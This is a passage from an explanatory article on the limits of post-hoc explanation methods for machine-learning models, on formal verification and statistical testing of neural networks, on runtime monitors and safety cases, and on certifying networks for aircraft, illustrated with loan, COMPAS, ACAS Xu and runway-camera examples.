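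Practitioners did not usually choose between methods on that basis. In a separate study, 25 researchers and data scientists compared conflicting explanations of a network's COMPAS predictions, preferring Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and the gradient-times-value method only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky if the purpose is to find out whether a model is doing something unexpected. Of the 14 participants who said they met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two used some measure of faithfulness. The first two groups, 12 people in total, make up the paper's headline figure of 86% for arbitrary or missing solutions.

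*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more often. A lender using such a network would get fewer conflicting explanations, but two methods can still agree on an explanation that is wrong.

Switching to a single, perfectly faithful method would not remove the problem either. Suppose salary and monthly bank deposits rise and fall together in a lender's data. Two networks may then be equally accurate although one relies mainly on salary and the other on deposits. A faithful method would rank salary higher for the first network and deposits higher for the second, so its ranking would not be stable across the two. It could be both faithful and stable only by leaving the two features unranked, which would make the ranking incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in general that no ranking can be faithful, stable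 and complete when features are correlated, and a computer has checked the proof. A lender that retrains its network could therefore send the same applicant a different list of reasons, with each list true of the network it describes.

### Attributions that are no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions from a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients can fail completely as predictions of how a model's output would change if a feature changed. People often read them as such predictions. If an applicant's income has a negative contribution, for example, they conclude that a higher income would help, or at least that income matters near its present value.

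The class consists of methods that are complete and linear, two properties that had been promoted as advantages. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

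For example, suppose a lender's score depends only on income, an applicant with an income of 40 scores 24, and the average score is 32. Completeness requires the contribution of income to be 24 − 32 = −8. Near an income of 40, the score could rise or fall as income increases, and the average could still be 32 in either case. The contribution would be −8 both ways, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether a small raise would help.

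Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, they construct a model that has both. They then treat the user as someone running a test, for example to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the test gives the right answer in each of the two cases. For any rule that relies on the attribution alone, the worst-case rates satisfy

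specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over some interval around the applicant's value, with some reference cases outside that interval. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with simple, piecewise-linear shapes elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption, but linear models do not, and SHAP and integrated gradients describe linear models correctly.

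This worst-case result leaves open whether training produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, and few people read a heat map one pixel at a time. The results on tables are harder to dismiss, since one of the datasets was about credit approval.

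SHAP still divides the gap in scores exactly as its definition promises. The theorem concerns what people infer from the division. Gradients remain reliable for very small changes, and for larger ones the user can simply run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than a rate L, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ. Trying n random values in that range finds it with probability of at least

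1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the model are enough for a 92% detection rate. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a detection rate above 90%.

### Shapley values for irrelevant features

Shapley values can also mislead about the decision itself, even when nobody is asking what would happen if the applicant changed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three yes-or-no features that can be read as a loan rule. The lender approves existing customers with a good repayment record and new customers with a guarantor. It refuses an existing customer with a poor record and a guarantor.

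Her guarantor played no part in this. Once the lender knows that she is an existing customer with a poor record, it refuses her regardless. Yet if all combinations of features are equally likely, the guarantor gets a Shapley value of +0.125:

| Feature | Applicant | Shapley value | Needed to guarantee the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customer | Yes | −0.250 | Yes |
| Good repayment record | No | −0.375 | Yes |
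| Guarantor | Yes | +0.125 | No |

The positive value arises because the calculation includes stages at which the lender does not yet know that she is an existing customer, and at those stages a guarantor improves her chances. Conversely, for an existing customer with a good record and a guarantor, being an existing customer gets a value of exactly zero, although it is part of one set of facts sufficient for approval.

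Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 possible rules with four yes-or-no features. In 99.67% of them, at least one applicant had an irrelevant feature with a non-zero value, and in 61.72% at least one had an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one. These percentages make the problem sound more frequent than it is, because one bad case among a rule's 16 possible applicants is enough to count the rule. Wrong rankings occurred in 105,184 of about a million combinations of rule and applicant, or roughly one in ten. Most of the rules would also be unrealistic as lending policies. Models built from six public datasets are more realistic, although the study again treated all inputs as equally likely. The share of cases with an irrelevant feature ranked too high ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%.

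One objection is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva reply that earlier advocates had promised that a feature without influence would get a contribution of zero. They add that they cannot see how else people could use the values without being misled. The objection is mathematically correct, because the +0.125 accurately describes an average. But a letter listing reasons for a refusal is about one decision, and the applicant would reasonably assume that any feature in it affected that decision. Marques-Silva's group has since worked on correcting the scores, in papers that *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) cites.

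### Explanations with guarantees

The right-hand column of the table comes from another kind of explanation, called abductive. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. For the existing customer, the explanation is the rule "if an existing customer has a poor repayment record, refuse". This rule has been proved to hold for the model, so its faithfulness is not in doubt.

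Finding one such set is straightforward in principle. The program starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each feature, it checks whether any combination of values for the free features could change the decision. If so, it fixes that feature again. With 20 features, this takes 20 checks.

The checks take a lot of computation because each one must prove something about every possible input of a certain kind. Huang and Marques-Silva worked from complete tables of inputs and outputs, which they consider realistic for at most 30 to 40 yes-or-no features, and a small photograph has thousands of pixels. A formal verification tool may complete the proof without listing every case. Efficient algorithms exist for decision trees, but for some more general logical circuits, deciding whether a feature belongs to any minimal set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm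 does it in a time that grows only as a power of the number of features. A decision can also have exponentially many minimal sets.

A guaranteed explanation may still be unhelpful. In the loan formula, an income of 40 does not guarantee refusal, because an applicant with that income and no debt would score 36, above the pass mark of 30. A debt of 15 does not guarantee refusal either, because a high enough income would compensate. The only guaranteed explanation is therefore "income and debt", which the applicant could have guessed.

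In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) ask which explanations reveal anything about a complex model. They imagine someone who knows the model's family, such as all decision trees, and has seen one prediction. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the one prediction allowed.

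By this standard, gradients, SHAP values and ordinary counterfactuals are uninformative when the model may be arbitrarily complex. For example, a lender might correctly tell an applicant that she would have been approved with €7,500 less debt. Under the loan formula, €8,000 less would also be enough, but a complex network might still reject her, because the approval could apply to little more than that one point. Collecting any finite number of these explanations does not help either.

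The same methods become informative if the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example a decision tree of limited depth. Two kinds of explanation are informative even for complex models. One is a rule that holds without exception across a region, much like an abductive explanation. The other is a counterfactual that is provably the closest, because any smaller change would leave the decision the same. But the programs people use to find counterfactuals rely on approximate searches and do not prove that the result is the closest.

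This standard is strict because it counts only conclusions that are certain. SHAP fails it even for some additive models, where it reports each feature's contribution exactly, because the contribution of an income of 40 need not resemble that of 41. In practice, many models are probably smoother than the theorem allows for. Günther and colleagues leave for future work conclusions that are only very likely, and their proofs cover tabular data but not text or images. A lender therefore needs evidence about how smooth or simple the model is alongside an explanation.

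### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

If useful explanations require a simple model, a developer might as well use one from the start. Rudin (2018) had already reached this conclusion with a less mathematical argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the original model and make it unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users don't know which ones.

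A simple model that matches another model's output may still not explain it, because the two can use different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so an approximation may use race even if COMPAS does not. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

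Her main example of an alternative is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences meets the second rule, and a 30-year-old with one meets none, so the list predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It minimises

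(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them, and it found the best list in under a minute.

Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Mistakes are also more likely in a long questionnaire. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With the short list, a defendant can check every fact himself. He can also see that the list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man even with a clean record, which may be unfair, and his lawyer can challenge it in court.

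The comparison is weaker evidence about deep networks than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if it were published. Comparisons of simple and complex models on the same data give better evidence. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression and a neural network both predicted COMPAS risk groups with 84% accuracy. On a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, logistic regression scored 74% and the network 70%. There were only 200 test applicants, so the difference is about eight people and may be due to chance, but the network showed no advantage. A network might outperform logistic regression for a bank with millions of files and detailed transaction histories.

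Rudin also rejects the trade-off between accuracy and explainability in DARPA's notional graph. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, she and her colleagues found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. They gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. A readable model made this easier, so interpretability can improve accuracy in such projects.

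She attributes the continued use of black boxes partly to money, since a company can't easily charge for each use of a three-rule list, and partly to the effort and expertise that interpretable models require. She therefore considers a rule that would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would require companies to report the accuracy of the best interpretable model. This would cost a lender little, and it would measure the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in each case instead of leaving it to general argument.

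### Images, sound and text

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as income or number of arrests. A short list of rules about pixel values could not find a runway in an image, and short rules would also struggle with sound waves and with sentences, whose meaning depends on context. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. She argues that designers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, though it is a weaker kind of interpretability than a rule list offers.

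*Disentangling Visual Transformers* recently proposed a classifier designed to be interpretable at the level of image patches. Like a heat map, it can show which parts of the image the classifier used as evidence, but not what it detected in them. Rudin gives an example of this problem in which the evidence for a husky and for a flute looks essentially the same.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem in language models to standard training, which does not tie a network's output to variables that a person could inspect. Post-hoc methods may therefore give a faithful account of the network but can't guarantee one. The paper proposes building that connection in during training. Researchers are extending Rudin's programme to language, but the firm evidence that interpretability does not reduce accuracy still comes from tabular data. Interpretable models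 also have limits, since people in the Microsoft apartment experiments who could see a model's formula were no better at catching its mistakes.

### Uses that survive the criticism

Post-hoc methods are easier to defend as tools for developers than as reasons for the people a decision affects. Rudin mentions a medical network that was picking up the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine, not the anatomy. She says an interpretable model would have exposed this, and concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have too. Once a heat map highlights the word, the developer can cover it up and run the network again. The explanation only has to suggest what to test, so the developer loses little time if it is wrong.

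Günther and colleagues similarly regard post-hoc explanations as useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional false lead does little harm, but not as a basis for firm conclusions in legal or safety-critical settings. In those settings, the provider may also have something to hide, and developers can build models that give auditors misleading explanations.

A lender with a deep network can apply the developer's method to its own letters. If an attribution identifies debt as the reason for a refusal, the lender can rerun the network with several lower debt values and small changes to the applicant's other data. A few dozen runs take very little computing time. They would show whether less debt would have changed this decision, and whether the answer holds for amounts close to the one in the letter.

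## Proving and testing that a network is reliable, 2017 onward

Rerunning a network on altered inputs gives direct evidence about its behaviour, whatever its reasoning, but a few dozen runs test only a few dozen inputs. To rule out a dangerous output across a range of conditions, engineers need either a proof that covers every input in the range or enough tests to put a statistical limit on the failure rate.

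### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard example for proofs is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the best advice for each encounter in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and they worried that it would not fit on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

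Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The advice with the lowest score is chosen. Each network has 300 ReLUs (rectified linear units) between the inputs and the scores. A ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

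Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) also wanted to cover the inputs between the simulated ones. Their program looks for an input that violates a stated property. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds.

Every ReLU is either on, passing its total through unchanged, or off, giving zero. Once the state of every unit is known, the network is a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard technique for linear inequalities, can answer the question. Trying every combination of states for 300 units would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex instead lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for a unit that has needed five repairs. After it had split about a tenth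 of the units, the rest often had only one possible state.

These are some of the results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (first of two such properties) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
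| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violation found | 11 hours |

The violation was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. The developers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. Proving the other properties and finding this fault did not require knowing why the network gave its advice.

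### Why verification is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by showing how to turn logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can check the condition "A or B or C":

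y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)).

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. For "not C", the network uses 1 − c. A final unit adds up the results, and for a puzzle with 50 conditions the sum can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could always verify networks quickly could therefore also quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP. Nobody has found such a program, but NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks were far from that case.

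Theorists often relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some fixed c > 0. Combined with the construction above, it implied that the worst-case time for verification grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a 3-SAT algorithm that takes roughly 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, which eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any c > 0. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that results that assumed the hypothesis may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. The refutation does not affect NP-completeness, which never depended on the hypothesis.

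The refutation is unlikely to speed up the verification of real networks. The new algorithm works on logic formulas with conditions of a fixed length, and translating another problem into that form can add too many variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that even on logic formulas, no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the search technique that practical solvers use.

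### Bounding a network's output by hand

The leading verifiers now estimate the range of a network's output and split the problem only where the estimate is too loose. Suppose a tiny network computes

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x),

and safety requires y to be above 0.25 whenever x is between −0.5 and 0.5. The simplest method follows the range of each part separately. ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.5. So y is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. This proves nothing, since the range includes values below 0.25.

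Those low values never occur. A result of zero would require x to be −0.5 in one unit and 0.5 in the other, but both units receive the same x. Splitting the range at x = 0 recovers some of the lost information:

- If x is between −0.5 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(x + 1) is at least 0.5, so y is at least 0.5.
- If x is between 0 and 0.5, ReLU(x + 1) is at least 1 and ReLU(x) is at most 0.5, so y is again at least 0.5.

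Both halves are above 0.25, which completes the proof. Computer scientists call this strategy branch and bound. A verifier splits a case, bounds each part, sets aside the parts it has proved, and splits the rest again. The number of cases can double with each round of splitting, so tighter bounds save a lot of computation.

One way to tighten them is to keep formulas in x instead of plain numbers. On this range, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line 0.5x + 0.25, and ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. Therefore

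y ≥ (x + 1) − (0.5x + 0.25) = 0.5x + 0.75 ≥ 0.5,

with no split at all. For the upper bound, ReLU(x) is never below ax for any slope a between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 1 + (1 − a)x. A slope of 0 gives a maximum of 1.5, as before, and a slope of 1 gives the true maximum of 1. A verifier called α,β-CROWN chooses such slopes automatically with the same kind of calculus that trains networks. It also feeds the information from each split back into the bounds, and it runs these calculations on graphics processors.

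### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Developers of these tools have compared them every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. In 2025 the main track had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 it had 13 tools and 24 sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

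α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, with an average time limit of just under two minutes per problem. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours, on older hardware, for each proof of the first property in the table above. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

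The 94% figure is weak evidence of how often verification would succeed on a network from industry, because the entrants vote on which problems count and nearly a third of the problems involve a single network that classifies sentences and has about 4,000 parameters. Only 18 problems involve the largest network.

A better guide is a set of image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. For each network, α,β-CROWN tried to prove that the answer for each of 10,000 test photographs would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to a fixed amount on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The photographs came from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two collections of very small photographs.

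| Photographs | Largest change | Correct answers | Correct and proved stable | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so provable stability comes with a large loss of accuracy. The wider network has a lower proved share than the standard one, but it might be more stable. If all the undecided cases turned out to be stable, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. A developer who chose between them by proved share would partly be selecting for how easily the verifier can analyze the network.

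Verifiers also produce incorrect results. α,β-CROWN gave one in the competition's main track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. In the long term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so two programs can disagree about whether an input near a limit violates a property. Reluplex rounded numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not make its answers fully rigorous. In the 2026 competition, the organisers ran every reported counterexample through a fixed reference program, but Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases have no answer independent of the software. A proof for an aircraft would therefore have to allow for rounding in the aircraft's own computer. PyRAT, which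 came third in the competition, can account for rounding on ordinary processors.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks too large for these tools, because it only has to run the network, not analyse it. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard formula in 2019. The method makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them, and returns the most common answer. The noise for each colour value is drawn separately from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

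Suppose the network gives the winning answer on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. The winner then stays the same for every change to the photograph smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.

The formula works because the noisy copies of the original photograph overlap with the noisy copies of a slightly altered version. In the worst case, a change of size d lowers the winner's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above half until d reaches R.

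For example, if colour values range from 0 to 1, the noise has σ = 0.25, and the network gives the same answer on 90% of the noisy copies, then R = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. An attacker could change a single colour value by up to 0.32, or 82 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, without changing the answer. But a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes all of them equally, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.0008 to each value, about a fifth of one step.

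More noise can widen the radius, but it also makes photographs harder to recognise. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the network's answer on the clean photograph. Because the software estimates p from a sample, a developer can claim the guarantee only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Thousands of runs per photograph may be acceptable for a medical scan but would be difficult for a camera on a landing aircraft.

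### How much testing a failure rate requires

Testing can measure performance on realistic inputs without any formal property, as long as someone can recognise a failure. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect record is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

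A runway camera that handles 3,000 independent test approaches without an error therefore has a failure rate of at most about one in a thousand. If the 1.5 million simulated ACAS Xu encounters had been a representative sample with no failures, the failure rate would have been at most about two in a million per encounter.

Aviation's target for a catastrophic failure condition is a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Any change to the network's weights also puts the earlier test results in doubt.

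Driverless cars have a less demanding target than aircraft, because human drivers have far more fatal accidents per hour than airliners. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than American drivers. The drivers' rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Commercial fleets can cover such distances, but they collect this evidence only after the public is exposed to the risk.

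All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Three thousand frames from the video of one landing are much closer to one trial than to 3,000. The trials must also cover the places and seasons in which the network will be used. Suppose a developer tests the runway camera on 3,000 summer approaches without an error, but 2% of real approaches take place in snow and the network fails on half of those. The real failure rate is then 1%, ten times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. More summer photographs would not reveal the failures in snow, and would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

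### Writing down what a runway is

A proof avoids the sampling problem by covering every input in a range, but someone has to state the range and the required output. This was possible for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write a condition such as "closer than this distance and directly ahead" in numbers.

The first attempt at writing a requirement can be wrong. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, which may have been a turn.

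Correct scores do not guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other either, because that also depends on how the aircraft move after each piece of advice. Katz and colleagues left this for future work. Some tools in the 2026 competition, such as CORA, can analyse a network together with the machine it controls. One set of competition problems covers the whole range of states for nine control tasks, but each task has only two to six variables.

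Nobody can write the equivalent requirement for a camera, because a complete definition of "pedestrian" in pixel values would have to include a person in a wheelchair, a child in a costume, and someone half hidden behind a van. Researchers therefore prove a substitute, local robustness. They take a photograph with a known answer and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer.

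Local robustness is useful against an attacker who makes changes too small to see. For a runway camera, the more serious hazards are fog, low sun and snow, which greatly change most of the picture. A proof of local robustness also covers only images very similar to one photograph, so it does not establish what the network will do at an airport outside the test set.

Some of the competition's problems are closer to physical changes. In one set, the task is to check whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another set attaches an image generator to the network under test. The generator produces a road scene from a few numbers, including the distance to a car ahead, so a requirement can refer to that distance instead of pixels. The proof covers only scenes that the generator can produce,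 and somebody still has to show that those scenes match what a real camera would record.

Proof is much easier when the requirement is clear, as recent work on ordinary software shows. Proofs about existing code used to take experts years, but in 2026 AI greatly reduced the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The requirements came from existing test programs. Each test had tried many inputs, and the proof extended the check to every input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

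Similarly, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used AI systems to complete machine-checked proofs of the correctness of cryptographic code in production use. In both projects, the requirement was available in advance. "Never access memory outside the permitted area" means the same for every program, and cryptographic operations have exact mathematical definitions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the right model of the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but the runway camera supports their argument. AI could probably now help to prove that the camera's ordinary code never crashes and multiplies correctly, but that proof would not cover what the weights make the network do.

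### Monitors, redundancy and safety cases

A developer who cannot prove that a camera works in snow can exclude snow from its operational design domain, but the system then needs a way to detect snow. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safe response, such as handing control to the pilot, when they look wrong.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, built a small example called ADIMA, which identifies the type of LED lamp connected to an aircraft's electronics. It measures the lamp's voltage at various currents and passes the resulting curve to a classification network. If it misidentified another device as a lamp, it could start a fire, and the researchers rate this failure as catastrophic.

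Before classifying a curve, ADIMA therefore runs it through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on familiar lamps usually reconstructs their curves well and unfamiliar ones badly. ADIMA calculates the average squared difference between the input and the reconstruction,

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

and classifies the device only if this error is acceptable.

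The monitor is also a trained network, so it too needs evidence that it is reliable. Raising its threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. With camera images, it might also miss an unfamiliar scene that is easy to reconstruct, such as a runway covered in smooth snow. A simpler monitor could compare the camera's runway position with one from satellite navigation and abandon the landing if they differ by more than a set distance. Engineers can write and verify that comparison using ordinary software methods.

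Redundancy lowers the reliability that each component must have. Suppose two independent systems each fail undetected once in 100,000 flight hours, and an accident requires both to fail in the same hour. The probability of an accident is then 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is better than aviation's target. Testing can realistically support the figure for each system, because it takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or one year for the fleet of 100 aircraft in Rushby's calculation.

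Independence is much harder to establish. If 1% of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the joint rate is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times worse than the target. Two networks trained on the same photographs could easily fail together in snow if those photographs included none. The case for independence is stronger for a camera paired with a radio landing aid, because snow is unlikely to affect both in the same way. Luettig and colleagues similarly called for redundant parts of dissimilar design in emergency lighting, where a shared fault must not disable everything.

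A safety case is the written argument that connects all this evidence to the claim that the system is safe. ADIMA's developers structured theirs with the Overarching Properties, a framework that NASA and the US aviation authority helped to develop. It asks for evidence of three properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the system behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
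- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

For the runway camera, robustness proofs and test results would support correctness within the conditions they cover. Intent is harder to show, because the developer has to argue that the labelled photographs include every important kind of runway and weather. Innocuity is harder still, because nobody can identify the weights that the task does not need.

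A safety case makes the weak steps in an argument easier to find, though it cannot make weak evidence stronger. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. For example, "The test set contains no snow" is a defeater for the camera's claimed failure rate. The developer can answer it by testing on photographs of snow, or by adding a monitor that detects snow and providing evidence of how often the monitor misses it.

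## Certifying neural networks for aircraft, 2020–2026

An aviation authority has to decide whether the proofs, tests and monitors in a developer's safety case are enough. Before 2020, applicants had no guidelines on what evidence to provide for a trained network. The European regulator, EASA, has since developed detailed guidance, and engineers from industry and the authorities have drafted a technical standard. By autumn 2026, neither EASA's proposed rules nor the standard was final.

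### The gap in existing standards

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication was the 2021 review that found the traditional methods insufficient for machine learning. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to a meeting held by the US regulator, the FAA, attributes this to trained models getting their detailed design from data, which breaks the link between requirements and design.

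The committee wants to keep the existing standards for aircraft, systems and ordinary software, and to add one for the "machine learning constituent". This is the model and the data processing needed to run it, which developers treat as a single unit. For a runway camera, the existing standards would still apply to the display and to the requirement that the camera's guidance be accurate to within a certain number of metres. The new standard would cover how the developer shows that the network finds the runway well enough to meet that requirement.

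EASA worked with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up whose network finds runways in camera images. Their 2020 study produced the first proposed guidelines for the safety of machine learning in aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. The study introduced learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the training data and the tests of the trained model. A second joint study followed in 2021, and in 2022 the FAA published its own report on Daedalean's system, including flight tests.

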